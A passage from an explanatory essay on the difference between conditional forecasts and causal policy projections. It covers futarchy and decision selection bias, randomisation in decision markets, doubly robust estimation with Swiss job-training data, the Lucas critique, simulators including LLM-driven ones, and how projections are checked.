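The economist Robin Hanson has proposed using conditional forecasts to make decisions. In 1999 he described betting markets that would estimate the results of each of a decision-maker's options. He later used the name *futarchy* for a form of government in which voters choose the goals and betting markets determine the policies.

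Hanson's talk slides, *Conditional Markets*, use the example of whether to move US troops. A trader can exchange $1 for four tickets, one for each combination of moving the troops or not and war or no war. The ticket for the combination that happens pays $1. Suppose the ticket for "troops move and war" sells for 2 cents, and a ticket that pays whenever the troops move sells for 20 cents. Then the market's estimate of the probability of war, given that the troops move, is 10%. A general could compare this with the estimate for war if the troops stay. Newer markets often do the same thing more simply by refunding every bet if the condition does not come true.

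These prices are conditional probabilities, so a confounder can distort them just as it distorted Opus 5's answers. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight (2022), in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, gives a real example from a market that used points instead of money. Traders put the chance of someone using a nuclear weapon in combat that year at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine. They put the chance of a declaration at 5% and the overall chance of a nuclear launch at 6%, which implies

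P(launch | no declaration) = (0.06 − 0.05 × 0.18) / 0.95 = 5.4%.

Dynomight thinks the traders probably expected a no-fly zone to raise the risk through clashes between NATO and Russian aircraft. But traders who thought the zone itself was harmless could have produced the same prices if they believed that only unusually aggressive leaders would declare one, and that such leaders would go on to send tanks.

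The outcome can also cause the policy. If rising carbon emissions frighten voters into demanding a climate treaty, a treaty will be a sign that emissions have risen, even if it has no effect on them. A market can avoid this error by forecasting emissions in ten years conditional on a treaty in the next month, because emissions in ten years cannot cause a treaty now. Confounders remain, though. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, a later post by Dynomight, describes a hypothetical market on Tesla's share price if the chair of its board, Robyn Denholm, fires Elon Musk. Suppose traders think a new chief executive would do slightly better, but have also heard a rumour that Denholm hates Musk and would wreck the company to hurt him. If she fired him, the rumour would look more credible. The price conditional on firing Musk could therefore be low even though everyone thinks that firing him would help.

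The general objection is older than Dynomight's posts. Anders_H made it in 2015 in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, using the example of a society run by futarchy that chooses the wrong candidate in a presidential election.

Dynomight uses an example with two coins to argue that binding the decision-maker to follow the prices does not remove the problem. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. Each coin has its own market. When the markets close, the organisers flip the coin with the higher price, pay $1 for each of that coin's tickets if it lands heads, and refund all bets on the other coin. Anyone who wants heads should choose coin A.

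Now suppose that traders will learn whether coin B is the heads coin or the tails coin before the markets close. Someone who buys a B ticket early gets $1 if B is the heads coin, because its price will rise and the organisers will flip it. If B is the tails coin, its price will collapse and she will get her money back. So she cannot lose by paying any price below $1, even if she thinks B is worse than A. When Bolton Bailey ran this as a market, traders bid B's price far above A's, though the prices were right by the time it closed.

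### Hanson's replies

Hanson accepts that conditional prices can mislead in this way. He calls the problem decision selection bias, had already listed it in *Conditional Markets*, and says he discussed it in a talk in October 1999. He disagrees with Dynomight about how often it matters and how hard it is to avoid. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, he argues that the bias arises only if traders set a price, new information then arrives, and someone uses that information to decide. If no relevant information can arrive between the price and the decision, the bias disappears.

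The pause model illustrates his point. Suppose that when the market opens, everyone already knows whether there has been a shock, and that nothing else affects both Congress's decision and the risk. After a shock, the market's forecast of the risk would be 75% with a pause and 80% without one. These are the correct projections for a Congress deciding after a shock.

Hanson therefore recommends that people who know what the decision-maker knows be free to trade, so that the price reflects their information. He also recommends that the organisers announce the time of the decision just beforehand, so that traders need not worry about information that might emerge later. In *Decision Selection Bias*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he adds that the market should make the decision itself where possible, and that organisers should pay more for information just before they measure the price.

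Dynomight also devised a version of the coin game in which the bias lasts until the end. Each day the organisers draw a number from 1 to 30. If it is 1, they close the markets, and if it is 2, they reveal whether coin B is the heads coin. Closing and revealing are equally likely to come first, so a trader breaks even on a B ticket at about 74 cents, and the organisers flip B whenever the markets close before the reveal. Flipping B then lowers their chance of heads by only one percentage point. The loss would be larger if coin B had just a 50% chance of being the heads coin, because the break-even price would be about 67 cents, still above the 60 cents for coin A.

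Hanson concedes that basing a decision on such prices would be a mistake. He proposes running a separate market before each possible closing time, with the options to flip A, flip B, or wait. Waiting has value because the truth might come out tomorrow, and pricing it separately keeps that value out of the price of B.

A reader who commented on Dynomight's post made a different defence. In a market on cancer treatments, a trader might bid up "cut off the left leg" because she wins in the unlikely event that a patient's tests show it to be the right treatment, and gets a refund otherwise. But the bet is safe only while the treatment has no chance of being chosen before the results arrive. Once the price is high enough that it might be, traders who think it is a bad treatment have a reason to sell. On this argument, the prices of unlikely options are unreliable, but the option with the highest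 price may still be the best one. The daily draw is a counterexample, since B keeps the highest price despite the risk that the organisers will flip it.

Hanson also thinks the bias is rare. His evidence in the Overcoming Bias post is a set of diagrams about a company deciding whether to replace its chief executive. In one, the prices favour keeping her even though traders' own information favours dismissing her. He designed that case to be the worst possible, and under most other assumptions about how the two share values are related, the prices favour the right decision. But the diagrams do not show how often real decisions resemble the bad case. Legislation often does, because legislatures respond to wars, recessions and scandals that also affect the outcome, and months can pass between a price and a vote.

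### Leaving a few decisions to chance

Randomising the decision removes confounders. A government would not want to choose all its policies at random, but choosing a few that way may be enough. Dynomight describes a decision-maker who promises to roll a 20-sided die. If she rolls 1 to 19, she refunds all the bets and does whatever she likes, including following the market prices. If she rolls a 20, the bets count and she tosses a coin to choose the policy. Since bets count only when the coin decides, traders have no reason to treat the choice of policy as a sign of anything else.

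Hanson suggests a more limited version, in which a futarchy randomly rejects about 5% of the changes it would otherwise have accepted. A commenter on the post asked whether the bets would also have to be conditional on the rejection being random, and in the pause model they would. If Congress randomly cancelled 5% of the pauses it wanted, about 77 of the 1,535 futures would be affected. The disaster risk is 66% in those 77 and 62% where the pause goes ahead, so a trader who compared the two would see that pauses help. But a ticket conditional on "no pause" also covers the other 98,465 futures, so its price would stay at about 8%.

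Traders in decision markets may also lie to influence the choice. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm first formalised this problem, and showed that no scoring rule makes honesty the best policy for every trader if the decision-maker always picks the option with the best forecast. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011), illustrate the problem with a manager hiring one of two software developers. The market gives A a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and B an 80% chance. An expert agrees with B's figure but believes A's should be 70%. If she corrects only A's figure, the manager will hire B and cancel the market on A, so she will earn nothing for the correction. If she also pretends that B is incompetent and pushes B's figure below 70%, the manager will hire A and she will get paid.

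To see how randomising helps, suppose the expert earns $1,000 times the amount by which she improves the Brier score. Moving A from 60% to the correct 70% earns her (0.1)² × $1,000, or $10, on average. Moving B from the correct 80% to 65% costs her (0.15)² × $1,000, or $22.50, on average, but only if the manager hires B and sees how B does. If the manager always hires the favourite, the expert earns an average of $10 by lying about B and nothing by being honest.

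Now suppose that the manager hires the favourite with a probability of 95% and the other developer with a probability of 5%. She divides every payment by the probability of the hire she made, so payments after an unlikely hire are 20 times as large. If the expert is honest, she can expect 0.05 × 20 × $10 = $10 for her correction to A. If she lies about B, she still expects $10 for A but also expects to lose 0.05 × 20 × $22.50 = $22.50 on B, for a net loss of $12.50. Her average pay for each prediction no longer depends on which developer the manager is likely to hire, so she has no reason to steer the choice. The same rule fixes the problem with the two coins, because the organisers will sometimes flip coin B even when everyone knows it will land tails, and the early buyers will then lose a large bet.

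Chen and colleagues prove that a payment rule can give every expert a strict reason to report her own belief if and only if every option has some chance of being picked. Suppose the manager will certainly not hire B. Two experts who disagree only about B would then expect the same pay as each other for any given report, so no rule can give each of them a strict reason to report her own belief. Dynomight similarly proves that when a market cancels bets if the final price is too low, no payout formula can make people always bid what they believe.

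Even rare randomising leads to some worse decisions. In the hiring example, the manager hires the slower developer one time in 20, which lowers the chance of finishing on time by about half a percentage point. The market also becomes riskier to run. With a 5% chance of an unlikely hire, the most she could owe for the market on B is $12,800, which she would pay if traders had driven B's figure down to zero and she then hired B and B missed the deadline. With a 1% chance, the maximum is $64,000, and it grows without limit as the chance approaches zero. A manager with a fixed budget therefore has to accept some minimum amount of randomness.

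Dynomight's die avoids such large payouts but ties up traders' money in bets that the organisers usually cancel. A suggestion in the discussion of *No, futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw* is to run 1,000 markets on different questions and announce that all but one, chosen at random, will be void. Traders could then use the same money in all of them. ("EDT" is evidential decision theory, roughly the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news.)

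Keeping the promise to follow a random draw may be the hardest part. Chen and colleagues call it "simply not credible" that a manager would hire the slower developer because of one. If traders expect her to ignore the draw, they have no reason to be honest. A legislature would find the promise even harder to keep. Congress would have to pass a bill that most members opposed, or drop one they supported, because of a die roll, and it could vote to reverse the result the following week.

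Other arrangements limit what has to be random. Dynomight imagines funders collecting 100 proposals for expensive randomised trials, opening a market on the result of each, and paying for five chosen by lot. Hanson has suggested election markets in which bets count only if the vote is very close, so that chance more or less picks the winner. But a narrow win can have effects, such as riots, that a clear win would not.

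A later article by Chen, Kash, Ruberry and Shnayder includes a simpler method: ask a single expert to recommend an option, and pay her so that her interests match the decision-maker's. This may suit a company with one goal, but it is much less useful to a public that disagrees about goals, because the recommendation does not show what the rejected policies would have done.

### Four conditions, tested on a law

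FutureSearch tries to obtain projections without randomisation. Its "decision forecast" product gives an AI forecaster a list of options, such as donating nothing, $100 or $1,000 to an organisation. FutureSearch instructs the forecaster to imagine being in the room with the decision-maker, treat each option as a separate hypothetical, and allow for other people's reactions, including other donors following a large grant.

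FutureSearch says the method gives causal answers only when four conditions hold: one specific person is deciding, she supplies the context, she will decide soon, and the decision is hard to undo. The company presents these as lessons from experience and offers no theory for them, but there is a good reason why they should help. If the decision-maker tells the forecaster about everything that affects both her choice and the outcome, the forecaster can work within a single row of the pause table, where the conditional forecast and the projection agree. Deciding soon leaves little time for a new confounder to appear. These two conditions closely resemble Hanson's advice to let insiders trade and to announce the moment of decision.

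Grantmaking fits the conditions well. A foundation officer has the application in front of her, decides in the current funding round, and cannot recover the money once she has sent it. But supplying the context is harder than it sounds. In Dynomight's story, Denholm alone decides, could act next week, and would find the decision hard to reverse. The estimate is still wrong because the forecaster does not know her motives. A grantmaker who was impressed by an applicant over lunch and left this out of the file would create the same problem on a smaller scale.

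A pause on AI training does badly on all four. Passing it takes majorities in the House and Senate and normally the President's signature, so a forecaster has to ask what could make so many people agree, and ends up considering the shock again. No single person knows all the context, much of which is private negotiations. FutureSearch's question gave Congress until the end of the year to act, which left time for a shock to happen first. Neither choice is final, because Congress can repeal a pause or later pass one it has rejected. FutureSearch says it "didn't fix this example."

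Narrowing the question to a single senator who has to vote tomorrow satisfies the first and third conditions and perhaps the second, but the forecast is then about her vote, which will usually change nothing unless the result is close. She and her constituents want to know what the law would do. For that they need a projection from a model of the law's effects, with the assumptions about shocks, enforcement and repeal written down.

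It is uncertain how well decision forecasts work, even for grants. FutureSearch, assessing its own product, reports that they do as well as a great human forecaster giving advice, judging by the reasoning its staff have observed. It also points to the underlying forecaster's track record, but a forecaster can predict events well without being able to predict the effects of decisions, as the Brier scores in the pause model illustrate. A funder could run a better test by using a lottery to choose among borderline applicants and comparing the results with the forecasts.

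In the closest independent work, *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) gave AI models a report on turn 60 of Freeciv, a strategy game about rival civilisations, and asked what would happen later. They could copy a saved game and change one thing in it, so they could check forecasts of P(Y | do(A)) directly, which is normally impossible because history runs only once. One pilot switched a civilisation's government to a republic, and the other added 500 gold to its treasury. All nine models in the comparison had a positive average gain from being told about the change, between 0.013 and 0.062 depending on the model and the pilot.

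Lee and colleagues describe the pilots as demonstrations. The pilots did not test FutureSearch's product, and the game's computer-controlled players follow fixed rules. Lee and colleagues have also not yet released the matching questions about P(Y | A), in which a model would learn that a civilisation had become a republic on its own, perhaps because it was already rich or losing a war. Without those questions, the results cannot show whether a model that forecasts interventions fairly well would still confuse an intervention with news that the same change had happened on its own.

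## How outcomes under alternative policies are estimated

Analysts cannot rerun history with a different policy, so they infer its effects from what happened under other policies. Some compare people who were treated differently, either in a trial or in past records. Others write equations for how households and firms make decisions, then solve them for the new policy. Still others simulate a process, such as the spread of an infection, step by step. All of these methods rely on at least one assumption that cannot be fully tested against the data.

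### Comparing people in trials and records

To run a trial, an employment office could toss a coin for each newly unemployed worker and train those who got heads. The coin toss removes confounding, so the untrained group's outcomes show roughly what would have happened to the trained group without training.

Most estimates come instead from records of decisions that caseworkers made for their own reasons. Let X stand for everything the records contain about a person, such as her age, nationality and past wages. The analyst then needs two assumptions.

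*Unconfoundedness* means that among people with the same X, who got training is unrelated to how they would have fared with it or without it. In symbols,

(Y(0), Y(1)) ⊥ D | X

where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". The assumption fails if caseworkers favour people who seem motivated and do not write that down. Collecting more records of the same kind would not reveal the problem, because no record shows how a trained person would have done untrained.

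*Overlap* means that every kind of person had some chance of getting each option:

0 < P(D = 1 | X) < 1

If an office never trained anyone over 55, its records cannot show how training affects that age group. *Bridging the gap* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues) describes this as a common problem in public services, where past rules often limited help to certain groups.

Accurate forecasts are not evidence that either assumption holds. *Predictive estimation of economic outcome changes associated with legal frameworks* presents a "Counterfactual Policy Optimizer" that predicted economic outcomes better than older methods did. But the paper describes its task as regression on observational data, and explicitly not as identifying causal effects. Despite the optimizer's name, its results are closer to the conditional forecasts of the previous section than to projections.

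### A doubly robust estimate, step by step

If both assumptions hold, an analyst can estimate each potential outcome in several ways. One popular method is *doubly robust* estimation, which predicts the outcome and then corrects the prediction.

Worker A, the woman in the invented example, has a 35% risk of long-term unemployment with training. The office trained 20 of 200 people like her, and seven of those 20 became long-term unemployed. The analyst wants to estimate what the risk would have been for all 200 if the office had trained everyone.

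1. She fits a model that predicts the outcome with training from X. Suppose it gives 45% for people like A, which is too high, because it fits one pattern to all workers and the pattern is slightly wrong here.
2. She estimates the *propensity*, the chance that the office trains someone like A. It is 10%.
3. For each of the 20 trained people, she subtracts the prediction from what happened. The seven who stayed unemployed have a residual of 1 − 0.45 = 0.55 each, and the other 13 have −0.45 each. The sum is −2.
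4. She divides by the propensity, because each trained person stands in for ten people like her. That gives −20, or −0.10 for each of the 200.
5. She adds the correction to the prediction: 45% − 10% = 35%.

For a single person, the calculation is

score = μ(X) + D × (Y − μ(X)) / e(X)

where μ(X) is the predicted outcome with training and e(X) is the propensity. If the office did not train her, D is 0 and her score is just the prediction. A matching formula gives the scores for Y(0).

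The method is called "doubly robust" because only one of the two models has to be right. Had the analyst predicted 35% in the first step, the residuals would have added up to zero, so a wrong propensity would not have changed the estimate. If her prediction is wrong but the propensity is right, the correction removes the error. If she gets both wrong, say with a prediction of 45% and a propensity of 20%, she gets 40%. Neither model can correct for a failure of unconfoundedness. If the caseworkers had picked the 20 most motivated people, the method would still return 35%, and the true figure for the whole group would be higher.

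The individual scores look absurd. A trained person who stays unemployed has a score of 0.45 + 0.55/0.10, or 595%, and one who finds work has a score of −405%. The scores are meaningful only when averaged over many people, so analysts usually fit a further model that predicts them from X. The scores become more extreme when few people got the treatment, because the divisor is smaller.

### Job training in Switzerland

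Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution*, used this method to estimate what would happen if an employment service changed its rule for assigning people to programmes. Their data cover 100,120 people aged 24 to 55 who registered as unemployed in Switzerland in 2003. They kept only the German-speaking cantons, because offices in the other language regions assigned people differently. They also excluded 5,076 people who had found work before they could have started a programme, because counting them under "no programme" would have made having no programme look more effective than it was. That left 64,296 people, and they used half of them for the simulation.

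Each person had received one of six kinds of programme or none, and the outcome was whether they stayed unemployed for the next 12 months. After adjusting for citizenship and many other differences between people, Zezulka and Genin estimate that language courses lowered the risk of long-term unemployment by about 5 percentage points. A simple comparison would suggest the opposite, since 48% of the people who took a language course became long-term unemployed, compared with 41% of those who had no programme. However, 68% of the people on language courses were foreign citizens, who had more trouble finding work whether or not they took a course. They also estimate that vocational and computer courses lowered the risk by about 11 points, while job-search and employment programmes raised it by 2 or 3.

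Unconfoundedness is more believable here than in most such studies, because the records identify the caseworker and include her judgment of how employable the client was. Overlap is weaker, because only 423 of the 32,148 people in the simulation (1.3%) had taken a vocational course. A typical residual in that group therefore gets a weight of about 76.

The simulation compared two ways of prioritising people for programme places. The employment service in Flanders contacts people at the highest risk first. Austria planned to concentrate its support on people with middling prospects because it expected courses to make little difference to the rest. Zezulka and Genin represented the Austrian plan by putting people between the 30th and 70th percentiles of risk first. Under each rule, they assigned people either the available programme with the best estimated effect for them or one chosen at random.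 They repeated the simulation with up to five times as many places.

| Rule | Long-term unemployed, existing places | Gender gap | Long-term unemployed, five times the places | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What caseworkers actually did | 41.4% | 3.9 points | – | – |
| Highest risk first, best programme | 38.6% | 3.2 | 34.6% | 0.9 |
| Highest risk first, random programme | 40.0% | 3.6 | 38.3% | 2.2 |
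| Middling risk first, best programme | 38.6% | 3.4 | 34.6% | 1.2 |
| Middling risk first, random programme | 40.2% | 3.7 | 38.3% | 2.4 |

The programme people got mattered more than their place in the queue. Choosing the programme by its estimated effect lowered long-term unemployment by about 1.5 percentage points more than choosing at random, and by 3.7 points more when there were five times as many places. Putting people with middling prospects first was no more efficient than starting with those at the highest risk, and it left a slightly larger gender gap (the rate for women minus the rate for men).

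Zezulka and Genin also tested risk scores with a fairness constraint. One version, "equal opportunity", requires the model to flag the same share of women as of men among those who do become long-term unemployed. With the existing places, the highest-risk-first queue and the best available programmes, this constraint widened the gender gap from 3.2 points to 4.1, a larger gap than under the caseworkers' own decisions. Women in the data were actually at higher risk, so pulling their scores towards men's moved them back in the queue for the useful courses.

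To get from individual estimates to a rate for the whole country, Zezulka and Genin add up over every type of person x and every programme d:

new rate = Σ P(Y = 1 | x, d) × P(x) × P_new(d | x)

The first two terms come from the old records, and the last comes from the new rule. This works only if the first two terms stay the same when the rule changes, so the courses must be as effective as before for each type of person, and the mix of people losing their jobs must stay the same. The new rule also must not put anyone on a programme that nobody like her had taken.

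These assumptions are reasonable for a modest change in who goes first, but seem less so with five times as many places. If a computer course works mainly by getting its graduates hired ahead of other applicants, training five times as many people will help each of them less. The estimated gain from matching people to programmes may be too high even with the existing places. Zezulka and Genin did not account for the uncertainty in the individual estimates, and a rule that always picks the best estimate will often pick one that is too optimistic by chance.

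For the estimated outcomes to occur, caseworkers also have to follow the rule. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier large pilot that gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool recommending the programme with the best estimated effect for each client. The caseworkers largely ignored the tool.

### When people see the new policy coming

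Most people may not notice when an employment office changes its queue, but they will notice when a central bank changes its interest-rate policy. People who expect the new policy behave differently, so relationships that held for decades can stop holding.

Suppose workers and employers agree on wages a year ahead, according to the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour turns out cheap and firms hire more people:

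unemployment = 5% − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

For decades the central bank has aimed for 2% inflation, and everyone expects 2%. In years when inflation happens to reach 4%, unemployment falls to 4%. In years when prices do not rise at all, it is 6%. An economist who knows nothing about expectations plots the records and finds a perfect line:

unemployment = 6% − 0.5 × inflation

The government wants 4% unemployment, so it announces a 4% inflation target. People come to expect 4% inflation, so it no longer surprises them, and unemployment settles at 5%, the same as before, with inflation twice as high. The 6% intercept in the economist's line was 5% plus half of expected inflation, so the new policy raised it to 7%.

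Even if the years of high inflation had occurred at random, as in a perfect trial, the line would have shown the effect of surprise inflation. That would not have helped predict the effect of the government's plan, because everyone knew about it.

The economist Robert Lucas made the general point, known as the *Lucas critique*, in 1976. He wrote that people's behavioural parameters "vary systematically with the parameters" of policy. *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy* (2020), which quotes this passage, accepts the problem but argues that Lucas overstated it by treating it as insoluble in principle.

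Economists usually address this with a *structural model*, which describes how people make decisions in terms of things that policy should not change, such as how patient households are. In the example, the structural equation includes expected inflation. An economist who knows that equation can enter 4% for both inflation and expected inflation and get the right answer. The accuracy of the projection therefore depends on the equations, and economists disagree about them.

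### Building a policy out of old news

McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, try to meet the critique without committing to one complete model. They use episodes in which a central bank surprised people by changing interest rates immediately or by giving news about future rates. In a hypothetical example, an economist wants to know what would happen if the bank cut its rate by one point for two quarters and announced the plan at the start. The bank has never done exactly that, but she has measured the effects of two other surprises.

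| | Rate this quarter | Rate next quarter | Effect on output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise 1 | −1 point | −0.5 points | +0.4% |
| Surprise 2 (news only) | 0 | −1 point | +0.6% |
| Surprise 1 plus half of surprise 2 | −1 point | −1 point | +0.7% |

The combination in the last row has the same path of interest rates as the policy she is interested in, so she projects that output would rise by 0.7%. In both episodes people learned the whole path on the first day, so the measured effects already include their expectations. An older method, which McKay and Wolf trace to a 1995 paper by Sims and Zha, would use a new surprise every quarter. This method is open to the Lucas critique, because people would eventually stop being surprised.

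McKay and Wolf prove that their method gives the right answer under two conditions. The first is that the economy is linear, so that effects add up and a surprise half as large has half the effect. The second is that people care only about the expected path of interest rates, and not about why the central bank chose it. The second condition holds in many standard models, but it fails if people think the central bank knows something they don't, because a rate cut may then frighten those who take it as a sign of bad news.

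The linearity condition limits the questions the method can answer. McKay and Wolf say that the method suits comparisons between ways of smoothing out booms and recessions, but is less suitable for a permanent change such as a new inflation target. It would therefore be a poor guide for a government that wanted to raise its inflation target from 2% to 4%.

The method also needs more evidence than economists have. Matching any possible path over 20 quarters would take 20 different kinds of surprise, and McKay and Wolf had two, one that moved interest rates briefly and one that moved them gradually. They tested five rules for responding to a slump in investment, choosing for each rule the mixture of the two surprises that came closest to it. The mixtures matched four rules quite accurately but not the fifth, which holds the interest rate fixed. *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals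 as empirical and structural models* (2024), which obtains a similar result under the same restriction on how policy affects people, calls that restriction "a scope condition rather than a resolution of the Lucas critique". That seems fair, because the method shows which policies past evidence can be used to evaluate, and the Lucas critique still applies to the rest.

Measuring a surprise correctly is also hard. *Control VAR* (2025) points out that a surprise may reveal later policy that would have come anyway. If people learn from an unexpected rate cut that the central bank had already planned three more, a simple estimate will attribute the effects of all four cuts to the first.

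The estimates are uncertain too, and treating them as exact can lead to bad choices. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, asked what interest rates the US Federal Reserve should have chosen over eight quarters from the start of 2006, using data available at the end of 2005. They compared a "plug-in" rule, which treats the estimated effects as known, with a Bayesian rule, which allows for the chance that they are wrong. When the Fed acted through a new surprise every quarter, both rules gave much higher rates than the Fed set, though the Bayesian path was smoother and more moderate. The surprises had to be large for several quarters in a row, and it is hard to believe that people would keep being surprised. When the Fed instead announced its path at the start, the Bayesian rule still gave a moderate rise followed by cuts, but the plug-in path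 changed shape and even direction. In simulations, the plug-in rule's typical loss from not knowing the true effects was almost eight times the Bayesian rule's with repeated surprises, and three times with an announcement.

### Simulating the process

Epidemiologists usually start from a mechanism. In a simple epidemic model, each infected person passes the virus to, say, 2.5 others on average. If a distancing order cuts contacts by 40%, that number falls to 1.5 and the epidemic keeps growing. A 70% cut lowers it to 0.75, and the epidemic shrinks. Researchers may understand the mechanism of infection well, but they often have to make an assumption about behaviour, namely how much people will cut their contacts.

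An *agent-based model* represents the population as simulated individuals, each with its own rules. One might stay at home when a neighbour falls ill, while another goes to work regardless because it has to. This lets the modeller study policies that affect people differently, but she has to make many more assumptions about how people behave. She can also let the simulated individuals learn by rewarding them for certain results. She then assumes that real people want the same things and learn in a similar way.

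*Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting* (Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal, 2026) connects a small language model to six economic simulators. The simulators are dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, a family of structural models in which households and firms plan ahead while random shocks hit the economy. The language model acts as the policymaker. Each turn, it receives the state of the simulated economy, chooses which lever to change, such as the interest rate, and by how much, and gets a score for how close the economy comes to its targets.

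The paper mainly proposes a design. Dubey and colleagues checked that shocks reach the intended equations, but their tables comparing the trained model with simpler policymakers are still marked "TBD". They did try some policies by hand. In a simulated recession, a small interest-rate cut raised the score for economic harm from 216 to 219, and a cut ten times as large raised it to 248. Dubey and colleagues do not conclude from this that rate cuts are bad in a recession, because the score covered only a short period and the benefits of a cut can take several quarters to arrive. A language model trained on this score might therefore learn to do nothing.

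Better scores would not show whether the chosen policies would work outside the simulator. A model that learns to stabilise six simulated economies has learned how the simulators' equations respond, including where those equations are wrong. Dubey and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that the simulators are "not an oracle for the real economy". The set-up also cannot test how the public would react to a new policy, because the equations already specify that reaction.

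### Policies nobody has tried

A universal basic income paid to every adult for life would be hard to project by any of these methods. No country's records include people who had one, so there is no overlap. The propensity, or probability of receiving the policy, is zero, so a doubly robust estimate would require dividing by zero.

A trial could pay 1,000 people for two years, but it would measure the effect of a temporary payment to a small group. Someone who knows the money will stop in two years has a good reason to keep her job. If some of the 1,000 do stop working, they will be too few to change wages across the country, whereas millions of people stopping work might change them.

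A structural model can allow for both problems, but economists have to fit its equations to the behaviour of people without a basic income. McKay and Wolf's method requires past surprises that moved policy along a similar path, and there are none. A simulation can produce a figure for any policy, so it is tempting to use one where there is least evidence. Readers can't tell from the figure alone that the assumed behaviour has no precedent.

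Probably the best an analyst can do is publish projections under several assumptions about behaviour and state which assumptions matter most. A government can also introduce the policy in a way that produces evidence. Zezulka and Genin suggest building some randomisation into new allocation rules from the start, so that researchers can check the effects afterwards.

### When a forecast is enough

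Some decisions can be made without estimating how they would change the predicted outcome. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs to know how likely it is to rain, and her decision will not change the weather. If she would pay £1 to avoid carrying the umbrella and £10 to avoid getting soaked, she should take it whenever the chance of rain is above 10%. Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer called such cases "prediction policy problems" in a 2015 article. They contrasted the umbrella decision with that of a chief deciding whether to pay for a rain dance in a drought, who needs to know whether dancing causes rain.

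An equation makes the difference clear. Let π be the payoff, a the action and Y the state of the world. Then

dπ/da = ∂π/∂a + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂a)

The first term is the direct value of the action, which depends on the state. For example, an umbrella is useful in the rain and a burden in the sun. The second term is the value of any change the action makes to the state. An umbrella does not affect the rain, so the second term is zero and deciding whether to take one requires only a forecast of Y. The only reason to do a rain dance is to make it rain, and the second term measures the value of that effect.

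A forecast is enough to guide a decision only if it predicts the right thing. A rain forecast is enough for deciding whether to carry an umbrella, because carrying one doesn't affect the rain and everyone already knows what umbrellas do. An app that used past records to predict who will get wet could be misleading. It would give low scores to people who always carry umbrellas, and one who trusted her score might leave her umbrella at home. The low scores of the asthmatics with pneumonia were misleading in the same way.

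### Targeting by risk or by benefit

Public services often predict who will do badly and help those people first, without estimating how much the help will benefit them. This can still work well if the people at the highest risk also gain the most.

Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, tested the idea on data from five randomised trials of grants to very poor families in India, an American job-training scheme, smaller school classes in Tennessee, acupuncture for headaches, and liquorice for sore throats after surgery. They used each trial's control group to estimate each person's risk without treatment, which is a projection of Y(0), unlike an ordinary risk score. They also estimated each person's benefit with a doubly robust method and compared the results of helping those with the highest risk, those with the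 largest estimated benefit, and people chosen at random.

People at higher risk tended to gain more in most of the trials, but the estimates were very uncertain. Targeting by risk seemed to do somewhat better than choosing at random, though Sharma and Wilder could not rule out chance in any trial. The Tennessee class-size trial was the only one in which targeting by estimated benefit did significantly better than targeting by risk. In most of the others, the two methods performed similarly.

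The results changed when Sharma and Wilder assumed a much better model of who benefits, ranking people by their individual doubly robust scores. These scores use each person's actual outcome, so no office could know them in advance. Targeting by benefit then did clearly better than targeting by risk in all five trials. It usually still did better after they deliberately biased the data by removing treated people who had done well and untreated people who had done badly. It also did better when they gave a person at the 75th percentile of risk twice the weight of one at the 25th.

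This second test shows what might be possible with better data, but it probably overstates it, because scores based on what happened to someone include her luck as well as her real benefit, as the 595% and −405% in the earlier example illustrate. Sharma and Wilder conclude that the main obstacle is the lack of large and detailed data, more than bias or a preference for helping the worst off. They suggest that big administrative datasets may be worth using even though nobody randomised the treatment. The Swiss records, for example, cover far more people than a typical trial.

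An office with only a few hundred past participants may do about as well by ranking people by the risk they would face without help, which it can often estimate from records that predate the programme. This assumes that the people at highest risk gain the most. But in the American job-training trial, the one closest to Worker A's case, the estimated benefit was about the same at every level of risk.

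## How accurate projections have been, from epidemic models to language models

Projections are much harder to check than forecasts because a government never observes what would have happened under the policies it rejected. By contrast, anyone can compare last year's unemployment forecast with the actual rate.

Researchers often settle for checking a projection model against outcomes that did occur. Yang (2024), in *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, what American personal loans would have earned at interest rates the lender had not charged. Nobody could check those answers, so Yang also had the model predict returns at the rates the lender actually charged. Its best predictions explained 2.84% of the variation in returns, compared with 3.48% for a conventional machine-learning method. Yang describes predicting actual returns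 well as necessary but not sufficient for trusting the answers about other rates. For example, if the lender charged risky borrowers more, a model could predict returns at the actual rates just by recognising those borrowers.

### Wrong assumptions and wrong models

A projection can miss because the scenario's assumptions did not hold, or because the model was wrong even though they did. Suppose a model projects 50,000 hospital admissions this winter if 80% of people over 60 get a booster vaccine, and hospitals admit 70,000. If only 60% got the booster, the miss is little evidence about the model's accuracy. If 80% got it, the model was wrong. If 60% got it but hospitals admitted exactly 50,000, the model was probably wrong too, and its error happened to cancel out the effect of the wrong assumption.

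Schroeder defended the IHME's figure of 60,000 deaths by blaming the assumptions. Modellers can say something similar about almost any failed projection, so someone has to check the model separately. Sherratt, Srivastava and colleagues (2024) explain in *Characterising information gains and losses when collecting multiple epidemic model outputs* that this is difficult because a scenario's predictive performance always depends on both the assumptions and how well the model represents them.

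### The record of the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub

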